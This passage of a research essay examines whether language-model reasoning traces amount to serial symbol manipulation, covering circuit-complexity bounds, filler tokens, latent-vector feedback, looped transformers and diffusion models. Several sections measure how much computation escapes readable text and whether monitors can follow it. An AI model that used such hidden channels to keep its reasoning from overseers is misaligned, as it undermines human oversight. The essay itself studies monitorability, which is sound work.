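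The swaps can be combined in parallel, even though the task looks as serial as the work of Turing's clerk. Together, the first two swaps move whatever is in position 2 to position 1, whatever is in position 3 to position 2, and whatever is in position 1 to position 3, regardless of which cups those are. Five objects have only 120 rearrangements, so combining any two rearrangements takes one lookup in a table of 14,400 entries. A machine that combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, reduces the list from 1,000 to 500, then to 250, and so on, until one rearrangement is left after ten rounds. It performs 999 combinations, about as many operations as the trace has entries, but at most ten have to happen one after another.

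A million swaps would take 20 rounds, so this method's depth still grows with the number of swaps, though very slowly. A better method might need only fixed depth. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the swap problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates read at most two inputs. A fixed-depth circuit for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC1, making TC0 and NC1 equal. Most researchers assume they differ. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps without writing anything.

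The argument needs at least five cups. The rearrangements of four or fewer objects form a solvable group, and *Ceiling of a Task* notes that circuits of fixed depth are enough for solvable groups.

### Two meanings of "inherently serial"

Evaluating a circuit is harder to speed up. The input describes a circuit of, say, 1,000 gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier gates, and the task is to find the output of the last one. A model can again write out the values one after another. Pairing does not obviously work, however, because the state it would have to summarise keeps growing. The cups have 120 possible orders at every stage, but halfway through the circuit, later gates may need any of 500 earlier values, which have $2^{500}$ possible combinations. To process the second half before knowing the results of the first, a machine would have to handle every combination.

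Particular circuits may have shortcuts, but nobody has found one that works for all circuits. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives other problems of this kind. One is predicting the later state of Rule 110, a row of cells that update by eight simple rules. Another is predicting where colliding particles will be at a later time.

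Li and colleagues call a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside TC0, meaning that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size solves it. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition. They require the problem to lie outside TC, meaning that no circuit of polynomial size solves it even if the depth may grow as a power of log *n*.

| Problem | Is fixed depth enough? | Is depth growing as a power of log *n* enough? |
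|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string | yes | yes |
| Tracking five cups | no, if TC0 differs from NC1 | yes |
| Evaluating a general circuit | no, if TC differs from P | no, if TC differs from P |

Li and colleagues thus class tracking cups as inherently serial, while Liu and colleagues class it as parallel. The difference matters in practice because adding a few layers greatly increases the number of swaps a network can handle in one pass but does little for circuit evaluation. Showing that a task lies outside TC0 therefore does not show that a model needs a long trace to do it.

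Liu and colleagues also hypothesize that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial in their stronger sense. This hypothesis concerns the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that a parallel method might solve most cases that arise in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough.

### How long a trace has to be

A model whose trace grows only logarithmically with the input can solve only problems in TC0. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which reviews the few known lower bounds, observes that any problem outside TC0 therefore needs a trace that grows faster. For the cup-swapping problem, this leaves a wide gap between the lower bound and the obvious trace, which grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

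*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves much stronger bounds for a weaker kind of network. The network uses unique hard attention, meaning that each head reads only the position with the highest score, so it can't average or count. To compute the parity of *n* bits, such a network needs a trace whose length is proportional to *n*. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

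Comparing parity with AND, which is true only when all the bits are 1, illustrates the idea of the proof. A head can compute AND by searching for a 0, and once a single bit is fixed at 0, the remaining bits no longer matter. Amiri and colleagues show that for any function this kind of network computes with a trace much shorter than its input, it is possible to fix some of the bits so that the others, still a large share of the input, have no effect on the answer. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

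The same method gives linear bounds for multiplication and for finding a median. For a regular language, the network needs either no trace or one that grows in proportion to the length of the input. Deciding whether the cups end in their original order requires a linear trace. So a network with a fixed number of layers may have to write about 1,000 steps for a problem that a deeper one could solve in ten rounds.

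These bounds do not carry over to ordinary attention, which can average. Parity lies in TC0, and suitable weights could compute it in one pass. Yet trained transformers regularly fail on long strings unless they write out the running parity. Amiri and colleagues connect this failure to sensitivity. Flipping any one of the *n* bits flips the answer, and it is hard to train a model whose output depends so strongly on each of many tokens. A model may therefore need a trace for a problem that isn't serial in either sense, because training doesn't find the parallel solution.

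Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, consider a lookup task with an adjustable number of hops, *k*. The string baebcabebdea ends in a. After the previous a comes b, and after the b before that one comes c, so one hop gives b and two hops give c. A transformer with one layer has to write at least *k* tokens to make *k* hops, unless

$$m H p \;\ge\; c\,\frac{N}{k^{6}}$$

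where *m* is the width of its vectors, *H* the number of heads, *p* the bits of precision, *N* the length of the text and *c* a constant.

A deeper network needs no trace, because $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough to follow *k* hops. Once every position stores where one hop from it leads, the next layer can look up the hop stored at that destination and store where two hops lead. The layer after that reaches four hops, as in the pairing of the cups, and sixteen hops take six layers. Under a standard conjecture about distributed computing, the depth of a reasonably narrow network must grow as log *k*, so this construction is close to the best possible. Logarithmic depth is also enough to determine which points of a graph are connected to each other.

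The one-layer bound does not restrict networks at ordinary sizes. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 heads and 16 bits of precision, the left side of the inequality is about two million. Ignoring the constant, this exceeds the right side for a text of a million tokens, whatever the number of hops. The theorem restricts only narrow networks on enormously long texts. Sanford and colleagues do not settle how long a trace a network with several layers needs.

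### From growing inputs to trained models

These theorems concern what the best possible weights can do as inputs grow without limit. If Gemma 3 27B could combine the cup swaps in pairs and used five layers for each round, its 62 layers would be enough for twelve rounds, and 1,000 swaps need only ten. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't prevent a model of that size from solving the puzzle without writing anything. Experiments have to show whether training ever produces such weights.

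Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on the lookup task, using 100-letter strings and up to sixteen hops. Models with four layers could handle four hops, those with five layers eight, and those with six layers sixteen, as the researchers' formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in their construction.

Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Some learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write every partial result as a trace. A third group had to predict the same partial results at the input positions but could not read their own predictions, which tested whether traces help merely because they give the model more to learn from. With or without these extra training targets, models that wrote no trace mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, which is chance for picking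 one of five numbers, while shallow models with a trace solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which does not require a deeper model for longer inputs, shallow models without a trace did well at moderate lengths, though traces still helped with long inputs.

*Ceiling of a Task* measures how long a sequence small transformers can multiply in a single pass. The sequence consists of elements of A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Transformers that wrote the running product after every element were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 elements. Others worked without a written trace, although in training they received the correct running product at every position. They tracked the product for about the first 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Eight layers cannot process 110 elements one at a time, so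 the networks must have learned to combine several at once.

The paper predicts that any model without a trace falls to chance accuracy (1 in 60) on this task when the sequence is long enough. That prediction holds only if TC0 differs from NC1, since otherwise a circuit of fixed depth could multiply the whole sequence. The failures on sequences of 128 elements are better evidence about training than about TC0. At that length, the four-layer models without a trace got only a quarter of the answers right on another group with 60 elements, for which fixed depth is enough.

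Results from thinned-out traces support the same conclusion. Models trained to write only every *k*-th product stayed at chance, and only the full trace worked. *Ceiling of a Task* presents this as evidence that the trace has to grow with the input, but a trace with half as many entries grows too. Four layers could combine about 30 elements in one pass, so the network had enough depth to bridge gaps of two or three. Models did tolerate such gaps in the parity experiments of Amiri and colleagues, on strings of up to 500 bits, as long as the trace recorded at least about every third running parity. A model's ability to compute a step in one pass in principle is evidently a poor guide to whether it will learn to take a step that large.

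The theory fits even less well in the same paper's tests of open Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The problem is now described in words, as an object going through a list of rotations, and the prompt states what each rotation does to each of the 60 orientations. There were 200 problems at each length. With its full trace, the largest model got 62% right on problems with four rotations and 29% on those with eight, and beyond eight no model got more than 7.5%. Without a trace, no model got more than 3% at any length.

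*Ceiling of a Task* counts these results as confirmation. But a network with dozens of layers has plenty of depth for four rotations, and when the models wrote no trace, they did just as badly on groups that never need growing depth. A lack of steps can't explain their failure on twelve rotations either, since they were free to finish their traces. Perhaps they looked up the orientations incorrectly.

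### One long trace or many short ones

A developer can use the same number of tokens for one long trace or for several shorter ones that run at the same time. Liu and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where many easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

The cup problem can also be solved partly in parallel. Thirty-two traces could each combine about 31 consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, and one more trace could then combine the 32 results. The longest chain would have some 63 steps instead of 1,000, and the total number of steps would be about the same. This works because somebody has divided the problem into independent parts. Nobody knows a comparable way to divide the evaluation of a general circuit.

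More often, a program has the model attempt the whole problem several times and takes the most common answer. Voting protects against random errors. If a model gets each of 1,000 swaps right with probability 0.999, a single trace has no errors only about 37% of the time. But the wrong answers would probably be spread over the other 119 possible orders, so the correct order would easily win a vote among a few dozen traces.

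Voting cannot make up for missing steps. If every trace must stop after 500 of 1,000 swaps, and the model cannot do the rest in one pass, each answer is a guess, and a majority vote over a thousand guesses is no better than a single guess. The same limit holds in theory. A majority vote is a single gate in a TC0 circuit, so a polynomial number of traces of logarithmic length, followed by a vote, still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth.

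To test this on trained models, an experimenter would have to hold total computation fixed, for instance by comparing one trace of 16,384 tokens with sixteen traces of 1,024. The Qwen3 experiments instead cut off a single trace at various points up to 2,048 tokens, and the trace helped only from 512 tokens on. The models with short traces got no additional traces to compensate, so they had both less total computation and fewer serial steps, and either could explain the drop in accuracy. The third condition of Li and colleagues is a better control for what the model learns, but it also leaves the model with fewer forward passes. An equally long string of filler tokens would come closer to isolating the effect of serial steps, since it adds computation without lengthening the chain.

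Longer traces are not always better. *Reasoning about Reasoning* mentions a 2026 finding that longer traces go with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. This is only a correlation, and models may well write more when a question is hard or their reasoning has gone wrong. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model has to follow a chain of links. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task with a constant number of written steps, but a single-layer transformer can solve it with enough steps. A model can earn high rewards either by following the chain directly or by taking long, wasteful detours, so the length of a trained model's trace is weak evidence of how many steps the problem required.

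A trace can also be shorter than the serial work behind it. If Zhou and Lu's looped network ran its layers ten times per token, a trace of 100 entries would be enough for 1,000 swaps, but it would omit nine of every ten arrangements.

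## Computing without readable steps: filler tokens, latent vectors and diffusion

A looped network can leave nine of every ten steps out of its trace, and other methods leave out nearly all of them. A model may write only dots before it answers, feed its own vectors back into its input, or revise a whole page of draft text at once. Serial reasoning and symbol manipulation can therefore occur separately, since a model can produce a row of tokens without reasoning serially and can also carry out long serial reasoning without producing tokens.

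### Filler tokens add room but no depth

A filler token is a token without content, such as a dot, placed between the question and the answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the order of five cups after ten swaps and adds 100 dots before the word "Answer". The network runs all its layers at every dot, so it computes at 100 more positions, each of which can use information from the question and the earlier dots.

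When a model writes out a reasoning step, the top layer's result returns to the bottom layer as a token. A filler dot carries no result back, because it is the same whatever the network has computed. The dots are also known in advance, so software can process them all in one parallel pass. Attention can move a result from an early dot to a later one, but it reads only from the layer below, so each move uses up a layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many of these moves can happen in sequence, however many dots there are.

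For this reason, filler cannot take a model out of TC0, the limit on a single pass. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) argue this using circuits in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. If the number of dots is polynomial in the length of the question, the combined length of the question and dots is too. A circuit of the same fixed depth can simulate the network on this longer input, and its size is still polynomial in the length of the question, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial.

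Filler can still help with problems inside TC0 that require many separate checks. Pfau and colleagues use a task called 3SUM, which gives the model a list such as 05, 75, 22, 13. The model has to decide whether any three entries add up to 00 if it adds each digit separately and drops the carries. A written solution can list the sums of all six pairs and look for an entry that brings one of them to 00. For example, 22 and 13 make 35, and adding 75 gives 00. The pair sums don't depend on each other, so the model can use six filler dots to compute them all in one layer, then search for the third entry in the next.

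Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters on this task. With dots, the models reached 100% accuracy. Without dots, the models failed even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to twelve entries. They probably failed more because training didn't find a solution than because the architecture couldn't represent one. By one theoretical estimate, which Pfau and colleagues cite but dismiss as far too loose, an even smaller network could handle lists of 10,000 entries.

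The model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. It learned when the training data mixed examples with dots and examples with written pair sums, which demonstrated a method it could carry out in parallel. Training on traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not work. Most human reasoning depends on earlier steps in this way, so it seemed unlikely that ordinary training would ever teach a model to use filler.

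Earlier tests had similar results. Pfau and colleagues report that in 2023, Lanham and colleagues and, separately, Sachan found that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 answered no better with filler than without it. In Greenblatt's later experiments, however, filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on his three-step questions. The filler was 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on), and nobody had trained the model to use them.

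### What happens at the dots

Greenblatt could see only the answers, because the companies behind those models keep the weights secret. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could also look inside. They gave the models four kinds of question:

- One fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.
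- The sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- A letter from a name that the model has to find first, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A system of equations, such as *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, followed by a request for 3*da* − 79.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
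|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled versions of the counting and alphabet sequences helped less. Very long filler reduced the gains. Filler before the question gave no gain, which fits the account above, since those positions can't attend to the question that follows. However, Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

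Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, wrote its own filler dots or numbers in 71% of attempts when the researchers showed it examples and asked it not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

DeepSeek V3 gained most on the equations, which is hard to explain if filler adds only parallel work, because each step of the solution needs the result of the one before. In the example, *ab* is 51, doubling gives 102, subtracting 21 gives 81, tripling gives 243, and subtracting 79 gives 164.

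Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where these values arise. This technique applies the network's final output step to a vector from a middle layer and lists the tokens that the vector would favour. They compared 500 equation problems under three conditions. With no filler, the values of the chain appeared one after another in successive layers at the position where the model answers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down.

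The filler work looks like one forward pass spread over more positions and bears little resemblance to a written derivation. This also explains how filler can help with a chain. The network already had enough layers for these few steps, as its 31% without filler suggests, and the dots gave it more positions in which to carry them out reliably. Brauer and colleagues call the comparison a visual aggregate on a single task and do not claim to have shown that filler and written steps use different algorithms.

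When the model had to add two facts, such as atomic numbers, the first fact was clearest at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still present but the total was missing, so it had found the numbers but failed to add them.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They pooled the favoured tokens from all the dots and the upper half of the layers, and gave the top 50 to another language model to interpret. For the questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly, this judge identified both facts 82% of the time. It relied heavily on context, such as fragments of element names, and its success fell to 36% when the list contained only numbers. The equations contain no such context, but the lens alone ranked the middle value of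 the chain among its top two numbers in 82% of cases.

An observer may be able to decode a value that the model doesn't use. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair added the same number to different facts. They copied the KV cache at the dots of one question, the donor, and used it to replace the cache at the other question's dots. With 100 dots, this moved the donor's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of cases where it had answered the donor question correctly and the other one wrongly.

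The equations gave a similar result in 409 pairs. The donor's answer rose from about 236th place to about 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it changed to the donor's answer in only 6% and more often to some other answer. The contents of the dots therefore affect the answer but don't determine it. The rest of the cache, including the original question, stayed in place during the transplant, so the answer position could still attend to the question directly.

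The effect also depended on which positions the researchers replaced. On sums of two facts with 50 dots, replacing only the 12 positions where the lens most often detected the first fact produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 positions did little.

A row of dots is a string of symbols that the model reads in order, but a reader can't learn anything about the calculation from the dots or their order. A researcher with the model's weights can recover some of the calculation, though this has been shown only for tasks whose intermediate values have short names, such as a number or a city.

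### Passing vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning is the reverse of filler, because the model works in serial steps without writing tokens. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced an early version, Coconut, in 2024. Coconut feeds the top layer's vector straight back into the bottom layer as the next input, without turning it into a word. It can do this for many steps before the model returns to writing text.

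On the cup puzzle, such a model could hold the order BCADE in a vector, combine it with the next swap, and pass on a vector for the new order. Each pass depends on the result of the previous one, just as in a written trace. Sheffield and colleagues note that if Coconut took 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth (the longest chain of operations without a readable result) would be 1,000 times that of one pass.

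A vector has more capacity than a token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that a model that feeds information back as a vector could also carry several continuations forward, whereas a sampled token commits it to one. If a clue leaves two arrangements of the cups possible, a single vector might represent both until a later clue rules one out. A written trace can also keep both, but it has to describe each one in words.

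With Coconut's vectors, a reader no longer has any reason to expect the steps to be in a known language. An ordinary model's tokens begin as imitations of human text. Training can make some tokens more likely than others, but it cannot adjust a token slightly to make it more useful to the next pass, because tokens are discrete. Coconut's vectors are continuous, so training sends error signals from later steps back through them and adjusts them in whatever direction improves the result.

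Using discrete steps would not be enough to make the reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues describe a 2026 method, abstract chain of thought, that adds new tokens to the vocabulary and trains the model to reason with them without tying them to any human language. The model passes on one symbol at a time, in order, as Turing's clerk does. This is serial symbol manipulation by the formal standard of the first sections, even though nobody has a dictionary for translating the symbols.

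### Loops inside a single token

A looped transformer also passes vectors from one step to the next, but the steps are repetitions of its layers for a single token. If the loop covers all the layers and runs *k* times, the opaque serial depth is *k* times that of a single run.

This limit depends on how the cache is organized. In the usual looped design, each round at a new position reads only what the same round stored at earlier positions. Sheffield and colleagues warn about a variant in which different rounds share one cache, so the first round at a new token can read what the last round stored at the previous token. A finished result can then return to the start of the loop without going through the text, and the unreadable chain grows with every token.

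Zhou and Lu, whose network divides both the trace and the context window by the number of loops, had to work within the stricter design. Their network simulates a machine that keeps its data in queues, reading the oldest symbol and adding a new one at each step. Suppose the network performs four steps per token and one queue holds nine symbols. The symbol needed at any step was then written eight steps, or exactly two tokens, earlier. The network therefore stored it in the same round, two positions back, where the current round can read it. If the queue held eight symbols, the needed symbol would have been written seven steps earlier, in a different round, and the current round could not read it. Zhou and Lu therefore make the length of every queue one more than a multiple of the number of loops.

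The network uses the same weights however many loops it runs, so the number of loops sets how many hidden steps replace each written one. The proof holds for a high number of loops only if the simulated machine uses enough memory.

The result is a theoretical construction, untested by experiments. Its tokens are codes for the state of a machine, not words. Zhou and Lu suspect that this method would be hard for a model to learn, because ordinary training corrects only the tokens in the text and would not directly supervise the states between them.

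### Words and vectors side by side

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written trace and add a second channel next to it. In a standard transformer, the program uses the top layer's vector to choose a token and then discards it. Their model combines it with the chosen token to make the next input:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's vector from the previous position, $e_t$ is the vector for the new token, and the two *W*s are tables of learned numbers. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The old vector supplies the content, and the new token determines how much of each coordinate gets through. Producing a token takes less than 1% more computation than usual.

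Training with feedback is harder because each input depends on the result at the previous position. A standard transformer can learn from all positions of a text at once, since every input is known in advance. The researchers get around this problem by running the whole text several times. The first run is ordinary. For each later run, they shift the top-layer vectors one place to the right, combine them with the tokens, and process every position again in parallel. Three runs carry information across two tokens. Most of the training used a single run, and models that saw at most two runs became unstable when feedback continued for longer. Using three runs for 3% of the training batches solved this.

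The gains from feedback are moderate. Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters, then tuned them to follow instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 71.0% with feedback and 67.9% with the feedback switched off. A standard model scored 68.4% after the same amount of text and 70.1% after a trillion tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the standard model trained on a trillion tokens scored higher than the feedback model, 50.0% against 47.2%. The feedback model used 28% more computation than the standard model trained on the same text.

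Before instruction tuning, feedback often shortened the traces, as expected if the vectors carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples came from ordinary step-by-step writing and taught the model to write out every step again. They have not tested this explanation or whether reinforcement learning with feedback on would shorten the traces further.

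Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no serial depth in the long run, while Sheffield and colleagues put the same design among those that increase opaque serial depth the most. Both are right, because Wang and colleagues count all serial steps and Sheffield and colleagues count only the longest chain without a readable token. Feedback doesn't change the number of passes in a row, but the chain can now run through the vectors from beginning to end instead of going through a readable token after each pass. If a single pass is 2,000 operations deep and the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest unreadable chain grows from 2,000 operations to two million.

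The architecture permits that figure, but one of Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that their trained model uses very little of that capacity. They tried to rebuild the KV cache from the text of four answers to mathematics problems, which averaged about 420 tokens. An exact reconstruction takes one pass per token, in order, but three parallel passes over the text reproduced the cache to within about 1.2%, and the most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can carry feedback along only two tokens, so they should not have been able to recover a long calculation that the model kept in its vectors without putting it into words. In these four answers, the text still carried nearly all the information that lasted. A larger model with more training could behave differently, and someone reading its trace would have no way to notice.

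Developers might have reason to build one. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared models with and without this kind of feedback at four sizes, from 60 to 778 million parameters, to see what happens when good text runs out and developers have to train on it repeatedly. With a budget of two ordinary passes through the data, models with feedback needed 8% more computation than standard models of equal quality when there were only 12.5 unique tokens of text per parameter, but 44% to 48% less when there were 400.

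These savings apply to models of a fixed size. According to Huang and colleagues' fitted formula, feedback increases training compute by 20% to 27% but helps only as much as adding 10% to 19% more parameters. If the size can change, a larger ordinary transformer is therefore a slightly better use of training compute. However, the larger model needs more compute for every token it produces, which adds up for a company that serves millions of users. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) feeds back more information by returning the outputs of individual parts of the upper layers as well as the final vector.

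### Revising a whole draft at once

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google released in 2026, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and improves them all together over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In each round, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the network predicts a token for every position, and every position can read the later ones as well as the earlier ones. The program keeps the tokens about which the network is fairly certain and replaces the others with new random ones. When the predictions settle, the canvas becomes part of the text, and the model starts on the next canvas.

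Diffusion is in some ways closer to Gandy's machines than to Turing's clerk. As in the Game of Life, all the cells change together, and the process is serial only from one round to the next. A conclusion near the end of the canvas can appear first and influence the argument that leads up to it.

Along with the draft, the model receives a mixture for every position from the previous round. The mixture combines the vectors of all the tokens the model considered there, each weighted by its probability. If the network gave B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4, the draft shows only one of the two tokens, but the mixture is 0.6 times the vector for B plus 0.4 times the vector for C.

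The depth of the hidden computation depends on whether these mixtures count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens. For Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model with the same basic design, the bound is 21,235 operations per token. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's, if the intermediate drafts and mixtures are unreadable. If they are readable, the hidden chain of computation ends with each round, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

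The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the ratio to between seven and ten. The higher figure also covers an entire canvas, whereas the figure for Gemma covers one token. To write 256 tokens, Gemma would need about 5.4 million serial operations, about nine times as many as DiffusionGemma in its worst case. So DiffusionGemma does less serial work overall, but more of it between points where a reader is certain to understand the result.

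To find out which of the two ratios is fairer, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens in the mixture at each position and levelled out the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% also worked. Most of the tokens above that threshold were the final token for that position or a neighbouring one, or a word of similar meaning. Many of the top eight looked arbitrary, because the model is often so sure of its first choice that the other seven have very little probability.

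This is good evidence that the model passes little between rounds besides guesses about its own text. However, the tokens that remained kept their exact probabilities, which could in principle carry more information than the words do. The finding also depends on this model building its mixtures from token vectors, which pulls them towards readable content. Engels and colleagues warn that another architecture or a large amount of reinforcement learning might undo this. Sheffield and colleagues count the mixtures as unreadable whatever the test shows, and doubt that looking inside a model can fully replace a readable trace, particularly as models grow.

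Readable drafts also don't show how the model got from one draft to the next. In a left-to-right trace, later tokens cannot have influenced earlier ones, but on a diffusion model's canvas any token may have changed because of any other. Engels and colleagues found early signs of reasoning that does not follow the order of the text. This has not mattered much for practical supervision so far. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on tests of how much a monitor can learn from the model's output.

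### Depth and what passes between steps

In the table, *D* is the depth of one pass through the network's layers, and *T* is the number of tokens or vectors the model produces in sequence. A looped model repeats its layers *K* times per token, and a diffusion model takes *R* rounds to finish a canvas. The depths are approximate limits set by the architecture, and a trained model may use much less depth.

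| Case | Longest serial chain | Longest chain without readable text | What passes from one step to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | *T* × *D* | *D* | one token |
| Filler tokens | *D* | *D* | a fixed token that carries no result |
| Coconut | *T* × *D* | *T* × *D* | one vector |
| Looped transformer with a trace | *T* × *K* × *D* | *K* × *D* | vectors between loops, one token between passes |
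| Full-bandwidth transformer | *T* × *D* | *T* × *D* | one token and one vector |
| DiffusionGemma, one canvas | *R* × *D* | *D* if the drafts and mixtures are readable, otherwise *R* × *D* | a draft of 256 tokens and a weighted mixture for each position |

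## Whether the tokens are handled as symbols

Tokens are discrete, as marks on paper are, but a mark becomes a symbol only through the way someone uses it. "Symbol manipulation" covers several requirements, and a system can meet some of them without the others:

- The items come in distinct kinds, so each one definitely is or is not a 1.
- Operations depend only on form, meaning which items are present and how they are arranged. In the state *carry*, the clerk changes a 1 to a 0 whether he is adding up prices or ages.
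- The rules are general. They contain variables and hold whatever fills them, including numbers and names that the calculator has never met.
- Meaning is compositional, so the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on their arrangement. The binary numeral 1011 stands for eleven because of what each digit contributes in its place.

Tokens come in distinct kinds, so the open questions concern form, generality and composition. Turing's clerk doesn't need compositional meaning, since he would carry digits correctly even without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. People who read a trace do need it to know what the steps are about.

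### Symbols in the head and symbols on paper

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon trace symbol manipulation back to formal logic, which logicians had turned into a game with meaningless tokens. Their own definition of a physical symbol system also links the tokens to the world. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. If an expression designates a process that the system can carry out, the system can interpret the expression. Newell and Simon hypothesize that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

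A language model together with its text nearly fits Newell and Simon's definition. It writes expressions, and it can carry out a procedure that a user states in words. The expressions also persist, as the definition requires, although the model can't change or destroy them. Newell and Simon asked for an essentially unbounded number of expressions, but the context window limits how many the model can hold. They also required an expression for every process the machine can perform, which is harder to satisfy. The prompt "36 + 59" triggers both routes that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a user has no obvious way to trigger just one.

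In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols and that neural networks, which they called connectionist models, do not supply them. Connectionists and classicists, whose models descend from Turing's machine, both accepted internal states that represent things. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, only the classicists held that these states have parts and a syntax. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* illustrates this with "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

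Their main argument rests on systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A network without such parts could in principle have one ability and lack the other, so supporters of such networks would have to explain why people always have both. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a classical system, since one can build a Turing machine from simple units. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the classical view.

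In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defended networks whose numerical variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On his account, a concept such as "cup" is a pattern over many units, and the precise laws of thought apply to the units rather than to the concept. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew this argument but thought that finer features don't favour either side, because they are still representations and classical theorists had long used them too.

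This dispute was about what goes on inside a mind, but in a written trace the structured expressions are outside the network. A network with no internal symbols could therefore still be part of a system that manipulates symbols. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton had already proposed such an arrangement for people in 1986. They modelled the mind as a parallel network that settles on an interpretation of its input within a few tenths of a second, and it was hard to see how such a network could do logic or long multiplication by settling alone.

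Their answer was that people break a hard problem into a series of easy acts of perception. People can't see the product of 343 × 822 at a glance, but those who learned the method at school can write one number under the other, see that 3 times 2 is 6, write down the 6, and look again. Each look is a parallel process, and the written marks connect the looks into a series. Once 686, 6,860 and 274,400 are on the page, the same skill adds them up to 281,946. The four researchers regarded this as real symbol processing and suspected that it was the main kind people are capable of. They thought people do mental arithmetic largely by imagining the written work.

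They described inner speech in a similar way, as words that express only part of a person's internal state and then shape the next state when they become the next input. This closely resembles how a transformer generates text, with the forward pass in place of looking and the token in place of the written digit. Such a network can multiply without a general rule, as long as it can recognise what to write next. But if it recognises each step instead of applying rules, unfamiliar material should cause errors that the clerk's rules would not.

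Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning models learned reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating people who think out loud. They also argue that the models' success shows that many reasoning tasks don't require symbolic understanding. They leave open whether a trace puts into words some symbol manipulation inside the network, but find little reason so far to believe it does.

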